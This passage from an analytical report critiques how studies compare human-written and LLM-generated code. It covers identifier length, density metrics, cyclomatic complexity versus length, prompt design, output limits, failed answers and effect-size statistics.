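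The average for all three models therefore mixes names that ChatGPT chose with names that were mostly given to Qwen and DeepSeek. Improta and colleagues write that the models exceed the human baseline in Python and Java, but only ChatGPT clearly does so in both languages, and DeepSeek does so only in Java. DeepSeek's Python names are slightly shorter than the human ones. The supplied names also affect the vocabulary counts and the predictability of code before masking, because they put some of the developers' words in the models' code.

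In C, the group supplied the signature to all three models, and its example prompt includes an instruction to use "the exact function signature provided". The names in gpt-oss-20B's functions average 18.31 characters, compared with 18.33 in human-written functions, and the standard deviations are 7.84 and 7.85. A model that chose its own names would be very unlikely to come so close on both figures.

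Improta and colleagues instead argue that human C code comes mainly from systems and kernel software, where descriptive function names are already the convention, so the models have less room to write longer ones. This could explain why human names are longer in C than in Python or Java, although prefixes such as `server_` could too. But it does not explain why gpt-oss-20B's average is almost exactly the same as the human one, whereas copying, which the prompt asked for, does.

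The group reports that all the differences between authors in its main table are statistically significant, which would include this gap of 0.02 characters. That is compatible with copying, because the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, in its usual form, leaves out pairs with no difference. If a model copied nearly every name but usually shortened the few it changed, the result could still be significant.

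DeepSeek's C names average two characters fewer than the names in the prompts, which is harder to explain. Empty outputs are unlikely to be the reason. If the group had counted each as a zero-character name, about one output in nine would have to be empty to lower the average this far, and the standard deviation would be about 9.4 instead of the reported 7.95. DeepSeek's C functions also average fewer parameters than the human ones, 1.75 against 2.17. DeepSeek may have changed some signatures, or lizard may have measured extra functions that DeepSeek wrote alongside the requested one.

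### DeepSeek's long Java names

DeepSeek's Java function names average 18.11 characters, 4.33 more than the names in its prompts. Cotroneo and colleagues had measured an average of 19.32 and suggested that AI-generated Java functions have more verbose or explicitly descriptive names. This explanation seems unlikely for DeepSeek, which would have had to ignore many of the names in its Java prompts but not in its Python prompts.

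A more plausible explanation is that DeepSeek often wrote a class around the requested method. PMD, the Java analyser, gave 41,669 warnings about fields in DeepSeek's code that could have been final, and it also often flagged unused private fields. A field is a variable that belongs to a class, so many of DeepSeek's answers contained more than a single method. This could have raised the average.

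- **Class prefixes.** If lizard reported these methods with their class names, the group would have counted names such as `Server::parsePort`. The prefixes would not need to be common. If they averaged 17 characters, including the two colons, they would account for the whole gap by appearing on about a quarter of the functions.
- **Extra methods.** If the group included every method in an answer, the average would cover names that DeepSeek invented. A Java constructor, the code that sets up a new object, has the same name as its class, which may be long.

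Both explanations fit the wide spread of DeepSeek's Java names. Their standard deviation is 9.31, the largest for any author in any language, as one might expect if only some names had become longer. Both explanations also fit the Python results. DeepSeek wrote many classes in Python too, and Pylint gave 64,279 warnings about classes with too few public methods. But Python constructors are always called `__init__`, which has only eight characters, and lizard may not add class names in Python.

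Neither Naples paper describes a step that removed prefixes or extra methods. The group could test both explanations by finding the requested method in each answer and measuring only the part of its name after any `::`. The same check would be useful for ChatGPT's Java functions, in case some were inside classes.

### Names that models choose themselves

The models in *code_transformed* had to choose their own identifier names. The researchers asked six models to solve programming problems from Codeforces, a competition website, in Python and in C or C++. The models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and one model each from DeepSeek and Qwen. The researchers compared these solutions with ones people had submitted before 2020, when language models had little influence on code.

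The models tended to use longer function names than people did, and more names in snake_case. In Python, they avoided function names that were in camelCase, ended in digits or were in plain lowercase. The tendency toward longer names is therefore not limited to ChatGPT. It also appears in models from the two companies whose coding models did not show it in the Naples Python data, where the researchers had supplied the names.

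The difference may not be the same size in ordinary software. People in programming competitions write quickly, and nobody has to maintain their code afterwards, so they have little reason to choose descriptive names. *code_transformed* acknowledges that this collection of competition code does not represent human code as a whole. Published libraries, such as those in CodeSearchNet, are a more demanding comparison, and ChatGPT's names were longer than theirs too.

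To look for signs that models are changing how people name things, the team also collected 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to research papers from the start of 2020 to the third quarter of 2025. It averaged the naming data within each file, then within each repository, then across repositories, so that large projects would not dominate the results. The share of Python function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in the first quarter of 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Function names also became longer.

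Both changes match the models' naming tendencies, and snake_case became more common in computer science and in other fields. It also became more common in the C and C++ repositories, but variable names there gradually became shorter, whereas the models tend to use longer ones.

The researchers conclude that language models affect real-world programming style. The timing makes this plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers note that some of the trends began before language models were widely used, and they did not estimate how much of the code came from a model. They also gave each repository the date of its paper, so some of the code may be years older than that.

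The mix of repositories also changed. Fields other than computer science supplied 38% of the Python repositories in the first quarter of 2025 and 13% in the second. This shift cannot explain a rise that appears in both groups, but it could affect the size of the rise when the groups are combined.

Even if models caused the increase in snake_case, programmers may have replaced single-word names like `rotate` with multi-word names like `rotate_coordinate`, rather than switching from another convention. Counting the words in each name would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

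## Density: tokens and branches per line

Human-written functions have more lines, tokens and decisions than the models' functions, but a short function could do as much as a long one if each line contains more. Density metrics measure this by dividing one count by another, such as tokens by lines.

In the running example, version B is much shorter than version A but denser:

| Function | NLOC | Lexical tokens per line | CC per line | Decisions per line |
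|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10 | 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Version B | 2 | 9.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Version B, signature over three lines | 4 | 4.8 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Spreading version B's signature over three lines halves all of its densities, so that version B has fewer tokens and decisions per line than version A. Densities, like line counts, are therefore comparable only for code formatted the same way.

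### Tokens per line

Dividing the average token counts that Cotroneo and colleagues published by their average line counts gives these densities:

| Author | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| ChatGPT | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 13.3 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 13.1 | 10.0 |

The models' lines are up to 18% denser than human lines in Python and up to 12% denser in Java, but their functions are shorter mostly because they contain less code. DeepSeek's Python functions average 5.16 lines with 13.3 tokens per line, while human functions average 12.72 lines. At the human density, DeepSeek's tokens would fill 6.1 lines, still less than half the human average.

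Even the small difference in Python may not be real. These are subword tokens, so longer names or strings would raise the density without adding syntax. Any comments left in the human functions would raise their density too, because comments add to the token count but not the line count.

By contrast, Halstead volume, which does not depend on name length, suggests that human code is denser. In the 2026 data, human Python has a volume of 47.9 per line, compared with 38.0 to 44.1 for the three models. Human code also has the highest volume per line in Java and C. But volume exaggerates differences in length, so volume per line is inflated for whichever author writes longer code. Counting lexical tokens per line would be the best way to settle the question.

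### Branches per line

The result for branching depends on the formula. The table below uses the average CC and NLOC from Improta and colleagues. It shows CC divided by NLOC, followed in brackets by (CC − 1) divided by NLOC, the number of decisions per line.

| Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.32 (0.24) | 0.26 (0.19) | 0.23 (0.19) |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT; gpt-oss-20B for C) | 0.37 (0.22) | 0.28 (0.17) | 0.32 (0.25) |
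| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.39 (0.21) | 0.27 (0.14) | 0.28 (0.14) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.37 (0.24) | 0.31 (0.16) | 0.26 (0.18) |
| Average of the three models | 0.38 (0.22) | 0.28 (0.16) | 0.29 (0.20) |

The first formula gives every model a higher branch density than people in every language. Under the second, people have a higher density than the models' average in Python and Java. The models' average is higher only in C, and that average is misleading because gpt-oss-20B is the only model above the human figure.

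The order changes because every function has a CC of at least 1, even if it has no branches. A two-line function without branches has a CC of 0.5 per line, while a ten-line one has 0.1, although neither contains a decision. In general:

CC / NLOC = D / NLOC + 1 / NLOC

D is the number of decisions, and the last term depends only on length. In Python, that term is about 0.08 for the human average and 0.15 for the models' average. This difference of 0.07 is larger than the 0.06 gap from the first formula.

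Subtracting 1 from CC removes some of the effect of length, but not all of it, because a function also has a signature, which takes up at least one line and rarely contains a decision. That line is half of version B and a tenth of version A. If we leave out one line per function for the signature, the models again have a slightly higher density in Python, with 26.4 decisions per 100 lines against 25.7 for people. People still have the higher density in Java. Because the Python result reverses twice under reasonable formulas, it is too weak to support a claim about how people or models write Python.

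The constant can also distort comparisons between tasks. Huang and colleagues report complexity per 100 source lines for programs that passed LiveCodeBench's tests. For all ten models in their table, the figure is lower on hard problems than on easy ones. For OpenAI's o3, it falls from 48.3 to 37.5. But the programs for hard problems are about three times as long, and subtracting 1 from each program's complexity would halve the drop.

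### Ratios of averages and averages of ratios

Huang and colleagues divide the total complexity of a group of programs by the total number of lines. The tables above divide one published average by another, which gives the same result because the number of functions cancels out. Averaging the densities of individual functions can give a different result.

Suppose one author wrote version A, with a CC of 5 in ten lines, and version B, with a CC of 2 in two lines. The average CC is 3.5 and the average length is 6 lines, so the ratio of the averages is 0.58. The densities of the two functions are 0.5 and 1.0, which average 0.75. Version A has five times as much weight as version B in the ratio of the averages, because it is five times as long, but the two have equal weight in the average of the densities.

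The choice of method can change whose code looks denser. If a second author wrote two six-line functions, each with a CC of 4, the density would be 0.67 by either method, between the first author's 0.58 and 0.75.

The choice probably matters more for the human functions in the Naples data, because their lengths vary more. In Python, the standard deviation of function length is 1.2 times the average for humans and 0.8 times for the models. Researchers would need the individual functions to calculate each author's average density. They should also subtract the constant first, because it inflates short functions most, and an average of ratios gives those functions more weight.

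### Does complexity add anything to length?

Shepperd argued in *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric* (1988) that for a large class of software, CC is only a proxy for lines of code, and often a worse predictor than line count. If so, the finding that human code has a higher CC adds little to the finding that it has more lines.

In *Cyclomatic complexity density and software maintenance productivity*, Gill and Kemerer (1991) divided cyclomatic complexity by the number of lines to adjust for length, and called the result complexity density. They reported that it was a useful predictor of maintenance productivity, but only tested it on a small pilot sample.

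Graylin, Hale and colleagues (2009) argued that CC adds little to lines of code. In a passage included in Bugayenko's lecture slides *Cyclomatic Complexity*, they report that lines of code alone predict about 90% of the variance in CC, and that the relationship is linear and stable across languages and programming styles.

Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues (2015) tested this on 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions in *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC*. R², the share of the variation in CC that a straight line predicts from the number of source lines, was 0.40 for Java and 0.44 for C, far below the 2009 figure.

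They traced much of the disagreement to aggregation. When they summed the lines and the CC of all the functions in each file, R² rose to 0.73 for Java and 0.70 for C. A file with 20 functions usually has more lines and more decisions than a file with two, so both totals partly reflect the number of functions. Many earlier studies, including the one from 2009, had measured whole files. Assuming that a correlation between file totals also holds for individual functions is an example of the ecological fallacy, which is drawing conclusions about individuals from grouped data.

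Landman and colleagues also reviewed 33 earlier papers, and one of them shows how strong this effect can be. In 1984, Basili and Perricone found no correlation between lines and CC in 517 segments of Fortran code. But when they sorted the segments into five groups by size and averaged the CC in each group, R² across the five averages was 0.94.

The averages for the Naples authors are aggregates too. Across the four authors in a language, average CC rises almost in step with average NLOC, but this is weak evidence about whether a long function by any one of them has many branches.

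Landman and colleagues concluded that CC is not redundant with length. For example, a Java method of 100 lines can have a CC anywhere from 1 to about 40, with rare exceptions outside that range. However, a few enormous functions lower the R² between length and CC, which rises to 0.60 for Java and 0.67 for C when Java methods of more than 130 lines and C functions of more than 430 are excluded. So length predicts most of the variation in CC among functions of ordinary size, but two authors could still write functions of the same length with quite different amounts of branching.

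### Comparing functions of equal length

Dividing by length is a poor way to remove its effect, because density itself changes with length. The straight line that Landman and colleagues fitted to C functions is:

CC = 1.70 + 0.16 × lines

On this line, a 10-line function has a CC of 3.3, or 0.33 per line, and a 100-line function has a CC of 17.7, or 0.18 per line. People wrote nearly all of this code, so an author who writes short functions tends to have a higher density even without a difference in style.

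The same line allows a rough comparison at equal length. It suits the Naples data because the average function has almost the same length and CC in both C collections (26.36 lines and 5.98 in one, 26.41 lines and 5.97 in the other).

| Author (C) | Average NLOC | Average CC | CC that the line predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 26.41 | 5.97 | 5.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 14.51 | 4.68 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 7.05 | 1.99 | 2.8 |
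| Qwen2.5-Coder | 12.51 | 3.21 | 3.7 |

By this estimate, gpt-oss-20B's functions branch more than human-written functions of the same length, while DeepSeek's and Qwen's branch less. All three models had higher CC per line than people. The estimate is approximate because the relationship is not quite linear and very large functions influence the fit. A proper comparison requires data on individual functions.

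Researchers could match functions by length, keeping only the pairs in which the human's and the model's functare nearly equally long, and compare the number of decisions in each. This holds both the task and the length constant. But the remaining pairs would come from atypical tasks, where the model wrote about as much as the developer did, perhaps because the docstring was unusually complete. Matching functions from different tasks would keep more of the data but lose the benefit of pairing. Some functions would have no match, such as the two-line Version B, because CodeSearchNet contains no human functions that short.

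**Regression.** A regression can use all the functions and estimate how decisions increase with length:

log E(D) = a + b × log(NLOC) + c × author

E(D) is the expected number of decisions, and "author" is 0 for a person and 1 for a model. The coefficient c gives the difference at equal length. If c is −0.1, the model writes about 10% fewer decisions than people do in functions of the same length, because e^−0.1 is about 0.90. The coefficient b describes the effect of length. Dividing decisions by lines assumes that b is exactly 1, so that twice as many lines means twice as many decisions. A post on the blog Shape of Code calls assuming a linear relationship a common mistake. It describes a study whose metrics still correlated with length after the researchers divided by it, and reports that a suitable non-linear adjustment removed the correlation.

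Researchers should estimate the exponent b from their own data. Landman and colleagues published exponents for Java and C, but their *Corrigendum to: Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* (2017) reports an error in the code used for the logarithmic fits. The correction lowers the R² for C to 0.43 but doesn't change the paper's conclusions.

The regression also has to allow for functions without decisions, which made up 65% of the Java methods in that study. Researchers cannot take the logarithm of these functions' decision counts, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A count model such as negative binomial regression avoids this problem by taking the logarithm of the expected count instead. The spread of CC also grows with length, so the usual standard errors may be wrong. Resampling whole groups of functions that share a docstring would give more reliable intervals.

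**Length bands.** The simplest option is to sort functions into narrow bands, such as 3 to 5, 6 to 10 and 11 to 20 lines, and compare the distribution of decisions within each. This requires no assumption about how the number of decisions varies with length. To get a single figure, researchers can average the differences between authors across the bands, giving each band the same weight for both authors. If the bands are too wide, the human functions will still be longer within each one. The longest bands will contain few functions by DeepSeek or Qwen because their output was limited to 512 tokens.

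All of these methods measure something narrower than the raw averages do, because a function's length depends partly on who wrote it. If a model leaves out two checks, its function has fewer lines and fewer branches. An equal-length comparison would then match it with a shorter human function that may be complete, and could find no difference. Such a comparison can show whether two authors branch at different rates in the code they wrote, but only comparing whole functions for the same task can reveal the missing checks.

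## How prompts, sampling and data cleaning change the measured gap

The measured gap between human and AI code also depends on how researchers build the dataset. In the Naples data, human Python functions average about twice as many lines as the models' versions. Some of that difference could come from what the prompts left out, which tasks stayed in the sample, how much text the models could write, or how the researchers handled failed answers.

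### What a short docstring leaves out

A docstring of 25 to 40 tokens can describe what a function returns, but it leaves little room to describe the checks and settings that a human-written function may contain.

Xu and colleagues read 200 of ChatGPT's raw answers and found that it often filled gaps in the description with assumptions. In one answer, ChatGPT assumed that the function should return 1 on success. In another, it used an exception class, `CommandLineException`, that it assumed the user had already defined. In other cases it wrote no code because the description was too vague. Missing information can therefore make a function shorter or longer, or leave no code to measure.

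Two functions with the same description may also do different things, and neither Naples study tests for this. Improta and colleagues cite HumanEval pass rates of roughly 79% for DeepSeek-Coder and 88% to 92% for Qwen, but HumanEval problems are self-contained, unlike most functions in real projects, so these rates don't show whether the generated functions do the same job as the human-written ones.

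*The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2024) used 221 Python functions from GitHub projects that come with tests. Of these, 144 depend on other code in the same class, file or project. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral Small passed the tests on 47% to 52% of attempts. The rate was close to 90% for functions that needed only Python's standard library, but 31% to 41% for those that needed other code from their class. If the Naples functions are similar, the two functions in many pairs behave differently, which explains part of the difference in length.

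### Experiments that change the prompt

*Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviews 24 studies and lists prompt design and task specification among the main influences on quality. A prompt's effect on code length and complexity seems to depend on whether it adds information or only changes the wording.

Khojah and colleagues tested five additions to a plain description: two input-output examples, a request to reason step by step, a role for the model, the signature, and a list of available packages. They tried all 32 combinations on every task. Functions had higher complexity when the prompt included the signature or the examples.

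One of their tasks shows why this might happen. The plain description is "Convert nanoseconds to a time in fixed format", which doesn't mention time zones. The signature adds an optional `tz` parameter, and the examples give the expected output with and without a time zone. Either addition could lead a model to write an extra branch.

However, the team measured complexity only for functions that passed their tests. If a signature helps a model pass harder tasks, the average complexity of the passing functions can rise even if the model writes every function exactly as before.

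Changes in prompt wording seem to matter less. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) summarizes a study by Della Porta and colleagues that compared four prompt styles in developers' conversations with ChatGPT. Prompt style had no significant effect on cyclomatic complexity or the Halstead measures. A follow-up on 7,624 files found no significant effect on maintainability, security or reliability either.

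The example prompt for C begins by calling the model "a careful C code generation assistant". It appears to be the prompt for gpt-oss-20B, the only model that came close to human levels of branching in the C results. The word "careful" might encourage a model to add checks, but the studies of prompt styles suggest that any such effect is small.

Giving a model code to start from can change how much its output branches without changing the length much. *From Prompts to Performance* (2026) tested three models on writing parallel C++ programs, which split work across several processors. Some prompts contained only a description, while others added either a non-parallel version of the program or pseudocode, an outline of the steps in informal notation.

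| Prompt | Lines of code | Complexity | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 50.43 | 9.01 | 10.35 |
| With a non-parallel version | 52.70 | 10.23 | 8.86 |
| With pseudocode | 49.97 | 8.04 | 6.87 |

Complexity was 27% higher when the models were given the non-parallel version instead of pseudocode, but the number of lines was only 5% higher. According to the paper, this is because the models kept the structure of the program they received and added parallel constructs around it.

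*PolyCodeEval* (2026) compared functions that models wrote in isolation with functions they wrote as part of a whole file, with related code as context. The context significantly raised the share of functions that passed every test. In *More Than a Score* (2025), pass rates on HumanEval levelled off once the prompts contained a little detail, while pass rates on parallel programming tasks kept rising with more detail.

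Neither study measured length, and better code could be longer or shorter. A model with access to the project might add the checks that `parse_port` needs, or replace several lines with a call to an existing helper.

More detailed prompts would also change what the comparison measures. If researchers listed every check from the human function in the prompt, they would learn how compactly a model writes a given set of behaviours, but no longer which checks it adds without instructions. A study could use prompts with and without this list and treat the difference between the results as the effect of missing information.

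A later test by Improta and colleagues suggests that short descriptions don't always lead to short code. They gave Claude Opus 4.8, a model released in May 2026, only the language, signature and original description for 600 tasks, and set no output limit. Its functions averaged 98.7% of the human line count in Python, 94.9% in Java and 78.7% in C.

So vague prompts alone probably don't explain a twofold gap, but this test changed the model, the output limit and the tasks together. The group chose tasks on which at least two of the earlier models had each triggered three or more warnings. Longer code tends to trigger more warnings, so the earlier models may have written more than usual on these tasks.

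### Which tasks stay in the sample

The Python and Java samples contain only tasks that ChatGPT completed. Xu and colleagues discarded 48,160 of the Python tasks (14%) and 53,132 of the Java tasks (19%) because ChatGPT's answer was empty, incomplete or missing.

The Naples group then gave the remaining tasks to DeepSeek and Qwen and kept the failures of both. This makes ChatGPT look more reliable than it was, because its worst answers had already been removed. In the Naples data, 0.89% of ChatGPT's Python answers are empty or invalid, compared with 7.29% of DeepSeek's. The effect on the gap in length is unclear, because nobody has published the lengths of the human functions in the discarded tasks.

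Xu and colleagues removed 16,560 automatically generated Java functions. Many of these are getters and setters, which read or change a single value and usually take about three lines. Putting all the removed functions back would lower the human average in Java from 14.09 lines to about 13.3. But the models would presumably write three-line versions too, so the ratio between human and model averages would fall only from 1.81 to 1.78.

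### The 512-token limit

The Naples group limited each answer from the models it ran to 512 tokens. Improta and colleagues defend the limit with a human average of 87.21 tokens for Python, which is really the average for all four authors in the 2025 paper by Cotroneo and colleagues:

(142.45 + 79.33 + 68.37 + 58.68) / 4 = 87.21

A limit of 512 affects only the functions that exceed it, so its effect depends on the share of human functions above 512, not on their average of 142.45. The papers don't give this share, but their means and standard deviations allow a rough estimate.

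At the human average of 11.2 tokens per line, 512 tokens of Python is about 46 lines. If function lengths are log-normally distributed, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, about 3% of human functions would exceed the 512-token limit in both Python and Java. The share would be roughly 9% to 14% in C, where human functions are longer, if C averages 8.9 to 11.2 tokens per line.

The limit probably explains little of the gap in average Python function length. Under the same assumption, cutting every human function off at 46 lines would lower the human average only from 12.76 lines to about 11.9, still above the models' average of 6.56.

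It would have a larger effect on the spread, reducing the human standard deviation from 15.37 to about 11. But the models' standard deviations average 5.14, so less than half of the difference in spread would disappear. ChatGPT's standard deviation in Python is also low, at 5.75, even though Xu and colleagues ran it with default settings and without the Naples limit.

The 512-token limit matters more in C. It may have affected gpt-oss-20B in another way, because this model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the reasoning counted towards the limit, less room remained for code, but the paper doesn't specify whether it did.

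### Empty and broken answers

When an answer fails, researchers can count it as zero lines, drop it, or drop the whole pair. The choice can change the gap more than the failure itself. These five pairs, invented for illustration, include one very long human function:

| Task | Human lines | Model lines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
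| 5 | 70 | 12 | 58 |
| Average | 20 | 6.8 | 13.2 |

Now suppose that the model's answer to task 5 had failed:

| Treatment of task 5 | Human average | Model average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the answer as zero lines | 20.0 | 4.4 | 15.6 |
| Drop only the model's answer | 20.0 | 5.5 | 14.5 |
| Drop both functions | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |

If data cleaning removes only the model's answer to a task, a 70-line human function stays in the average with no model function to compare it with. Removing both functions keeps the comparison fair but excludes the kind of task on which human and model code differ most.

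Empty answers make up 6.9% of DeepSeek's Python answers (19,612 in total), so counting them as zero lines would lower its average length by 6.9%. The 2026 average of 5.66 lines may already exclude them. Improta and colleagues (2026) state that they excluded functions that did not parse, while Cotroneo and colleagues (2025) give no exclusion rule. Removing the zeros from the 2025 average of 5.16 lines would raise it to 5.54, close to the 2026 figure. If the group did start excluding empty answers between the two papers, the 2026 average needs no correction.

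It is less clear what happened to the human function when a model's answer failed. The paired tests need both functions, but each author's average could include functions whose counterparts are missing. When Improta and colleagues later selected tasks for a benchmark, they counted the tasks that had complete measurements for all four authors:

| Language | All tasks | Complete for all four authors | Share lost |
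|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 285,249 | 255,879 | 10% |
| Java | 221,795 | 193,837 | 13% |
| C | 280,518 | 177,611 | 37% |

In C, more than a third of the tasks lack a usable function from at least one author. Qwen alone had 18,541 empty answers and 26,754 that did not parse. The paper attributes the parsing failures to malformed or truncated functions and to answers that drifted into C++. If long human functions are common among the incomplete tasks, the gap on matched tasks is smaller than the published one. The researchers could check this by publishing each author's average for only the tasks that every author completed.

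Xu and colleagues removed human-written Python functions whose body was only `pass`, but neither Naples paper describes a similar rule for LLM-generated functions. Pylint gave about 31,000 warnings about an unnecessary `pass` in Qwen's Python code, so some of Qwen's functions may be unfinished stubs that lower its average.

### Qwen's unexplained change

Qwen's Python functions for the same 285,249 tasks averaged 4.47 lines in the 2025 paper and 7.23 in the 2026 paper, a 62% increase. The human average barely changed, from 12.72 to 12.76, and ChatGPT's went from 6.89 to 6.80. Qwen's cyclomatic complexity also rose, from 1.84 to 2.71. Neither paper explains Qwen's increases.

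Several explanations can be ruled out or look unlikely:

- **Random variation.** A model may write a different function each time it receives the same prompt, but over 285,249 functions these differences nearly cancel out. A second run with the same settings should change the average by a few hundredths of a line, not by 2.76 lines.
- **Removing failed answers.** Only 7,190 of Qwen's Python answers were empty or invalid. Dropping them all would raise the average from 4.47 to at most 4.59. To reach 7.23 by removing zeros alone, the group would have had to drop about 109,000 answers.
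- **New answers from Qwen.** The group could have run the model again with a different prompt or settings. But both papers report exactly 574,916 defects, 34,250 security findings and 63,265 unique tokens for Qwen's Python code. New answers would have changed all three totals, unless the group carried the old ones over.

The group may instead have measured a different part of the same answers. Pylint gave 57,252 warnings about names in Qwen's code that were already in use outside the function, which suggests that many answers contained more than the requested function. If the first analysis included short extra functions and the second did not, the second average would be higher. This is speculation, and the group would need to compare the two sets of measurements to confirm it.

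Human Python functions were 2.8 times as long as Qwen's in 2025 but only 1.8 times as long in 2026, and Qwen's functions went from the shortest of the three models' to the longest. The ratio of the human average to the three models' average fell from 2.31 to 1.95. If Qwen's average had stayed at 4.47 lines, the ratio would have fallen only to 2.26.

### Means, medians and significance

Function lengths are skewed, because most functions are short and a few are very long. The long ones raise the mean but hardly affect the median, the length of the middle function. For a log-normal distribution, the median follows from the mean and the standard deviation (SD):

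median = mean / √(1 + (SD / mean)²)

Applied to the published line counts, the formula gives these estimates:

| Language | Human median | Typical model's median | Ratio of medians | Ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 8.2 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Java | 8.5 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| C | 19.0 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

These figures are approximate because real lengths won't follow the curve exactly. They suggest that the median human-written Python function is about three lines longer than the median model-generated one, while the means differ by about six lines. Means are the right choice for estimating the total amount of code a team will have to read, and medians are better for describing an ordinary function.

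The median difference within pairs is a third option. In the five invented pairs, it is 3 lines, while the mean difference is 13.2. Improta and colleagues chose this median as their measure of effect size, but in their results section they report only means, standard deviations and significance levels for these metrics.

The five pairs also show why statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of a difference in samples this large. In the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the positive differences have a rank sum of 14 and the single negative one has a rank sum of 1, which gives a non-significant p-value of 0.125. If the same five pairs appeared 50,000 times each, the p-value would be almost zero, although the differences would be the same. With the real Python data, even a difference of about a tenth of a line between two means could reach p < 0.001.

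Cliff's delta measures how often one author's functions are longer than another's, and it doesn't grow with the sample. It compares every human function with every model function:

δ = (times the human function is longer − times it is shorter) / number of comparisons

The five pairs contain 5 × 5 = 25 comparisons:

| Human function | Model functions that are shorter | Model functions that are longer | Equal |
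|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lines | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 lines | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 lines | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 lines | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 70 lines | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 8 | 2 |

So δ = (15 − 8) / 25 = 0.28. It would be 1 if every human function were longer than every model function, −1 if every human function were shorter, and 0 if the human function were longer in as many pairs as it was shorter. Replacing the 70-line function with a 7,000-line one would not change δ.

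Cliff's delta does not account for the pairing. The human function is longer than its counterpart in four tasks and shorter in one, so the same calculation within pairs gives (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. This paired version suits the Naples design better because it compares functions for the same task. Improta and colleagues used Cliff's delta only to compare gpt-oss-20B with ChatGPT, and the values are in a separate data package, not in their article.

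The published confidence intervals may also be too narrow. The group resampled individual pairs, which treats each pair as independent. But the Java functions come from only 4,296 repositories, an average of 52 functions each, and functions in the same project often have similar styles and tasks. Resampling whole repositories would account for this. The wider intervals would probably not cast doubt on a twofold gap, but they could make small differences between models uncertain.

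### Code the models may have seen before

Improta and colleagues could not check whether the models had trained on the human functions, because the companies have not disclosed their training data. They argue that any overlap would make the measured gap smaller than the true one. They add that programmers also use models trained on public code, so some overlap is part of normal use.

The argument holds for the overall gap but not for the ranking of the models. If one model had memorized more of the originals than another, its functions would look more human for that reason alone. In Python and Java, the signatures in the prompts for DeepSeek and Qwen could add to this effect, because a distinctive function name may help a model reproduce the original.

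Khojah and colleagues provide indirect evidence that close copying is uncommon. They used CrystalBLEU to compare generated functions with the human originals, which also came from public GitHub projects. CrystalBLEU measures how many short token sequences two pieces of code share, after discounting sequences that are common in all code. Llama 3's average score was between 7.5% and 16.8%, depending on the prompt. Averages that low are consistent with a few near-copies but not with widespread copying. If the Naples models behaved similarly, overlap has probably not reduced the gap by much.

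Researchers could avoid the problem by using functions published after a model's training ended. For current models, though, such functions may contain AI-generated code, so the "human" label would be less certain. Private code written before 2020 would avoid both problems if its owners had never released it and would let researchers use it.

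## How results differ between models, tasks and real repositories

The Naples finding that AI-generated functions are about half as long as human ones comes from models released between 2023 and 2025. Other researchers have compared human code with code from newer models, on programming exercises and in real repositories, and their results conflict. Older models usually write shorter and simpler functions than people, but several newer ones write functions about as long or longer.

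### Older and newer models on the same functions

The current version of *Automatic Detection of LLM-Generated Code* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues, 2024) compares two older and two newer models on the same Python tasks. The researchers sampled 20,000 functions from CodeSearchNet, which is also the source of the Naples Python data, and sent each model only the docstring and a short request. They kept the 14,485 functions for which all four models returned a complete answer, and measured 18 metrics with the analyser Understand.

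| Model | Year | Compared with human functions | Metrics with a non-negligible difference | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | Shorter and simpler | 17 of 18 | 0.96 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | Shorter and simpler | 3 of 18 | 0.68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | Longer and more complex | 13 of 18 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS | 2025 | Longer and more complex | 18 of 18 | 0.80 |

A difference counts as non-negligible here if it is statistically significant and Cliff's delta is at least 0.147 in either direction. The AUC measures how well a classifier can tell a model's functions from human-written ones using their metrics. It is the probability that the classifier rates a random function by the model as more likely to be AI-generated than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

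The two Claude models belong to the same line of small models and received identical prompts, yet their code differs from human-written code in opposite directions. This is good evidence that the direction of the difference depends on the model, although four models are too few to establish a trend over time.

GPT-3.5's functions are much shorter than human ones, as in the Naples data. Cliff's delta for executable code is −0.51, with negative values meaning that the model writes less. Ignoring ties, a random human function has more executable code than a random GPT-3.5 function about three-quarters of the time. The difference in total lines is larger, with a delta of −0.68, but that count includes comments, which average 9.57 lines in human functions and 1.22 in GPT-3.5's. The human average is high enough that it probably includes docstrings, which the Naples group removed.

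All of these functions are standalone, meaning they don't depend on other functions or classes in the same file. Missing project context therefore cannot fully explain why GPT-3.5 wrote shorter code, though the docstrings may still have left out checks that the developers wrote.

The paper's introduction says that 72% to 89% of the metrics differ significantly between human and AI code, but its results table shows 94% to 100% for functions and 54% to 92% for classes. With samples this large, the number of non-negligible differences is more informative, and it ranges from 3 to 18 across the four models.

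The results for functions also don't carry over to whole classes. Rahman and colleagues repeated the comparison on 11,913 Python classes using 39 metrics. Classes generated by Claude Haiku 4.5 had non-negligible differences from human-written ones on only two metrics, while those generated by GPT-3.5 had them on 29.

### How gpt-oss compares with ChatGPT

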